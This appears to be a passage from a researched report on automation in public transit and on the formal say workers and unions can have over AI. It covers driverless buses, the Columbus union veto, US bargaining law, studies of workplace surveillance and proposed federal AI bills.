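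Driverless taxis have since tested the road argument on a large scale. Waymo was already running them in San Francisco when the brief came out, and has expanded to other cities. It has had to recall its software to correct faults, but its own studies have found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Software can evidently drive a car among pedestrians and cyclists more safely than people do. That is strong evidence against the forecast for vans, since a van is much closer to a taxi than to a 40-foot bus. The brief itself mentions Waymo vehicles providing on-demand trips for transit agencies in Arizona.

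The evidence is weaker for full-size buses. Waymo doesn't compare its vehicles with professional bus operators. A bus also takes longer to stop, and hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Bus operators routinely deal with roadworks too. One operator in the diary study had to memorize up to nine detours and 19 routes in a season. A transit agency can't easily withdraw from roads its software handles badly, as a taxi company can, because people depend on its routes.

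Waymo's record provides even less evidence about the work inside a bus, because a taxi normally carries one party at a time. A bus operator secures wheelchairs, calms arguments between strangers and responds when somebody collapses. In 2022 the industry had no standard for wheelchair ramps and restraints that work without a driver's help.

This is the more durable half of the brief's case, but it shows only that a bus needs a staff member, not necessarily a driver. If software could handle the road, an agency might replace the operator with a lower-paid attendant or with someone watching several buses from a control room. Martelaro and colleagues warned about proposals to downgrade operators to "monitor" status or make them remote. If the purpose were to cut wages, replacing operators this way would also be a clear case of what Akridge and Fox call neoliberal automation. Operators could also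 lose work without any bus becoming driverless, if passengers switch to robotaxis or an agency replaces a quiet route with on-demand vans.

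## What formal say should workers and unions have over AI, and could they get it?

Bus operators who don't want to become attendants or remote monitors need some way to influence whether that happens. Fox's most specific proposals are in the 2022 brief on bus automation, which she wrote with Martelaro and four others. The brief makes five recommendations, all well short of a veto.

### What the 2022 brief recommends

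Martelaro and colleagues addressed their recommendations to federal transport agencies:

1. Study the new tasks and stresses operators face when they supervise a bus instead of driving it, and develop training for this.
2. Support research on systems that help operators keep people safe, and update the rules as new technologies prove safer.
3. Set new oversight requirements for buses that manufacturers market as able to run without an operator aboard.
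4. Analyze the hazards of highly automated buses, help local transit agencies do the same, and include frontline employees and their unions.
5. Invest in ways to collect and share data on automated buses, including systems through which operators can report incidents.

The fourth gives unions a formal role. A hazard analysis sets out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what would reduce the risk. The Federal Transit Administration had already done one for driver-assistance systems and found that a trained operator offset many of the dangers. Nobody had done one for buses with software that takes over the driving. Martelaro and colleagues wanted analysts to consider such buses both with and without a skilled operator. This could reveal the dangers of removing the operator before any agency tried it.

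They wanted local agencies to do this work as part of the safety plans that federal rules already require. This makes the recommendation stronger than it looks, because the 2021 infrastructure law required transit agencies in larger urban areas to set up safety committees to approve those plans, with frontline workers' representatives in half the seats.

But this is a say over safety, and a cheaper attendant might satisfy the safety committee without protecting operators' pay or jobs.

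Fox's other statements don't settle who should make the final decisions. She was advising managers when she said in Carnegie Mellon University's *New research offers recommendations for integrating autonomous driving tech* that "Transit authorities need to examine the potential for changes now." Kang and Fox present essential workers as a key source for evaluating pilot projects. These statements support worker participation but don't propose a bargaining law.

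### A veto in Columbus

The Transport Workers Union, one of Fox's partners in the bus research, has won much more through its own bargaining. According to Axios' *Self-driving buses?* (2024), its contract with the Central Ohio Transit Authority in Columbus requires the union's consent to any form of autonomous transportation. If the agency introduces it, a qualified union operator must be aboard. The agency also can't lay off operators and mechanics, or cut their wages, because of new or modified technology, so it couldn't save money by reclassifying operators as lower-paid "monitors".

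The union said in *Winning contracts that fight autonomous technology* that it would use the wording as a template in other cities. In March 2026, the Transport Workers Union (2026) reported that it had presented the contract to other transportation unions. It described the contract as requiring "labor-management consensus" before the agency introduces any automated technology.

The timing probably helped the union win the clause. Driverless full-size buses were not ready for ordinary city service in 2024, so the agency was giving up an option it could not have used soon. A union that waits until the buses are ready will have to give up more for the same clause.

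### When must an American employer bargain?

The agency in Columbus agreed to the veto. Employers who don't want to share such decisions can often keep them.

The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, requires a company to bargain with its workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. The employer has to negotiate before changing them, but if the talks reach a genuine deadlock it can usually impose its final offer, so a duty to bargain is much weaker than a veto. The employer may refuse to negotiate over other business decisions, which lawyers call permissive subjects.

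New technology can fall on either side of this line. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers doing the same job. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision itself, only over its effects on the workers, such as severance pay, transfers and retraining. The Court expressly left automation for later cases.

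A union fighting automation would argue that its case resembles *Fibreboard*, because the work stays the same and the employer only wants it done more cheaply. The employer would call buying the technology an investment decision. Unions have a stronger case on surveillance. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board treated hidden cameras in the workplace as a mandatory subject of bargaining.

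The researchers May and Paris also found that AI's "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining" holds unions back, according to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*. They want the law to define technology more broadly as a "permissive" subject. If they mean "permissive" in its legal sense, this would achieve little. Employers can decline to discuss permissive subjects, so unions need technology to be a mandatory one.

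Contract negotiations can win a union a veto over automation, but the union can also give up rights in them. An article in METRO Magazine advises transit employers to seek contract language that reserves automation decisions for management and bans strikes over such changes. A union that accepts a clause like that may waive its right to bargain over automation.

The federal act does not cover public agencies, so state law decides what unions at city bus systems can negotiate. But under a rule unions call Section 13(c), an agency that takes federal transit grants must preserve existing bargaining rights and protect employees whom the funded project would leave worse off.

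### An agency buys an automated bus

Suppose a city agency plans to buy ten full-size buses that can steer and brake by themselves, at first with an operator aboard.

Staff begin by writing a specification. Changes cost least at this stage, but the union has no clear legal right to take part. Martelaro and colleagues describe a 2017 collision in Las Vegas in which a truck backed into an automated shuttle. The attendant, who had driven 40-foot buses for three years, pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual control. The operating company said manual mode was not intended for emergencies. Operators who had seen the specification could have asked for controls that a driver can use immediately.

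Next, the agency signs a purchase contract with the manufacturer. The union isn't a party to it, but can press the agency to require training, prompt repairs and notice of software changes, which the airport's cleaning staff never got for their robots. If a federal grant pays for the buses, Section 13(c) gives the union a formal opportunity to seek protection for its members. An agency with a contract like the one in Columbus would be unwise to buy buses before getting the union's consent, because it might not be able to run them.

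Much depends on who judges the pilot's results. Managers might count collisions and late arrivals. Operators would also notice how often they had to take over and whether sudden braking threw passengers to the floor. The union could negotiate in advance which results would end the pilot and get managers to promise not to punish people who report problems.

The agency's duty to bargain is strongest when it decides who will work on the new buses, what they will be paid, and where the other operators will go. Unfortunately for the union, the agency may already have the buses by then.

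A contract clause about new vehicles would miss later changes to buses already in service. Two years after the purchase, the manufacturer might send an update that lets the buses run without a driver, or a manager might start using the cabin cameras to rate operators. The phrase "new or modified technology" in the Columbus contract is useful because it can cover such changes.

### Why workers struggle to use their rights

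Workers often deal with unwelcome technology alone. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) studied how people respond to software that monitors them at work. They picked out 783 posts about workplace surveillance from 9,362 written on nine Reddit forums between 2019 and 2022, and analyzed a random sample of 200. They also interviewed ten people in six countries, four of whom had experience as managers.

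Many did not know what their employer was measuring. A man in India who evaluated chatbot answers learned from colleagues that he had to keep up an 85% productivity score, but never found out how the software calculated it. An online English teacher said she was paid less because of software that judged her gestures and facial expressions. It had detected smiles in only 17 of 30 minutes.

People resisted by working slowly or by using "mouse jigglers", devices that make an idle computer look busy. On Reddit, the most common suggestion was to quit. Few of the people Sum and colleagues heard from had taken collective action, and belonging to a union did not always help. An interviewer for the Canadian government complained to union representatives about monitoring, with little result. After the interviewer asked for extra breaks because of a disability, the employer demoted them and did not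 renew their contract. Workers on short contracts, like the housekeepers who turned down a "reject" button, can't safely use every formal right they have.

Reddit users are disproportionately young, white and male. The recruitment notice also mentioned surveillance, which probably attracted people who disliked being monitored. The study is therefore better evidence of how workers get around monitoring than of how many object to it. Many interviewees wanted stronger laws. Sum and colleagues supported this but warned that privacy laws such as California's protect individuals' data rather than workers' collective rights.

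Starting a union is hard even in well-paid industries. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum and colleagues interviewed tech organizers from 28 workplaces. One company shut down its internal chat for several weeks after learning of a campaign. Another offered all its employees money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. Another organizer said that investors withdrew when a campaign became public, and managers told staff that voting for the union would probably put the company out of business.

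American unions usually have to win recognition one company at a time, so the sale of a company can undo a successful campaign. In several cases the buyer treated the staff as new hires and did not have to recognize their union. Other campaigns won better pay, job security and limits on intrusive monitoring. The researchers found their participants largely through organizing networks, and three of the four authors had worked on union campaigns, so we learn little about colleagues who opposed a union for their own reasons.

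In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 documents about union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found that all three employers had used digital tools against the campaigns, though they did not specifically look for the employers' side. The software a union would want to negotiate over may therefore be the same software an employer can use to keep the union out.

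If a union reaches the bargaining table, researchers can supply data to support its case, but *Data Tactics in Worker Advocacy Research* advises caution. It examines 20th-century American campaigns in which reformers used data to win small improvements, and argues that these campaigns may have narrowed the debate and made bigger demands harder to justify. The bus project faces the same risk. The unions could use the diary study's count of equipment failures to demand repairs. But if they oppose driverless buses only as unsafe, they will have few arguments left once a manufacturer can show a good safety record. Operators who also want secure, well-paid work need to argue for that from the start.

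### What about everyone else?

Most American workers couldn't use these contract rights because they don't belong to a union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put private-sector union membership at 5.9% in 2024. Yet Reiber and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of US workers would vote for a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) recommends expanding the right to organize and bargain. Its *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* adds sectoral standards, which can cover a whole industry, including workplaces without a union.

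Other countries already rely less on organizing one workplace at a time. German employees can elect works councils, and an employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents Deutsche Telekom as a case in which this system benefited both sides. Spain's Riders Law entitles workers' representatives to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*. The same paper cites a 2025 Eurofound report that found agreements on AI in several sectors, though coverage was uneven.

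Hollywood is the nearest American equivalent, because its unions negotiate with the major studios as a group. The 2023 contracts included the writers' limits on AI and gave actors the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Some of the tech organizers saw this as a model. But the writers had to strike for almost five months, and few groups of workers could hold out that long.

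A veto also worsens the conflict between a union's members and everyone else, such as night passengers who would gain from cheap driverless vans. The tech organizers offer a partial reply, since some engineers joined campaigns mainly to help lower-paid support staff and contractors. But American law kept one union from including colleagues abroad, and management used this exclusion to turn those colleagues against the union. Passengers have to rely on the public officials who run the agency, who may already have agreed to the veto.

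The most serious objection is that bargaining could delay technology that helps people. METRO Magazine describes buses that park themselves in the depot and come to the operator at the start of a shift, which saves space and paid walking time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance increased problems solved per hour by 15%. The least experienced agents improved most, so a long delay would have especially hurt them. Marciniak replies that higher productivity doesn't automatically bring higher wages or shorter hours, and that bargaining can influence who benefits.

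That is a good reason to negotiate over pay and staffing, but a weak reason to delay a safety device. If "any automated technologies" includes automatic emergency braking, a union could delay equipment that saves pedestrians to win something unrelated. In the 2022 brief, Martelaro and colleagues wanted regulators to make room for technologies that had proved safer, such as cameras that remove a mirror's blind spots, and proposed grants for agencies that could adopt new systems quickly. This suggests a narrower veto, in which a contract could exempt proven safety equipment but still require the union's consent for changes that remove or downgrade operators.

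### Unions and AI governance

Some writers see union contracts as a form of AI governance. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that unions negotiating over AI act as representatives of the people, and that government agencies should not override the results with their own guidelines. This overstates whom unions represent, since a bus workers' contract also affects passengers, who never elected the union's leaders. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes extending collective bargaining beyond the workplace to the information that AI companies use.

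The main bills in Congress deal with dangerous AI models, and would give new powers to the government, not to workers or unions. Transformer described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

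Regulators' control over AI models and workers' control over how AI is used address different dangers. A hotel could use an approved model to set impossible cleaning quotas, and a bus operators' veto wouldn't stop someone from using a model to build a weapon. The two kinds of control are most closely connected inside AI companies. Some of the tech organizers wanted a say in what their employers build, and one data worker feared having helped to train AI weapons. Employees with a strong union contract could refuse such work, or report a danger, with less fear of losing their jobs.

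Fox has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On her website, she describes her subject as the effects of AI and automation on essential work and doesn't mention either issue, but that isn't evidence of what she thinks about them.
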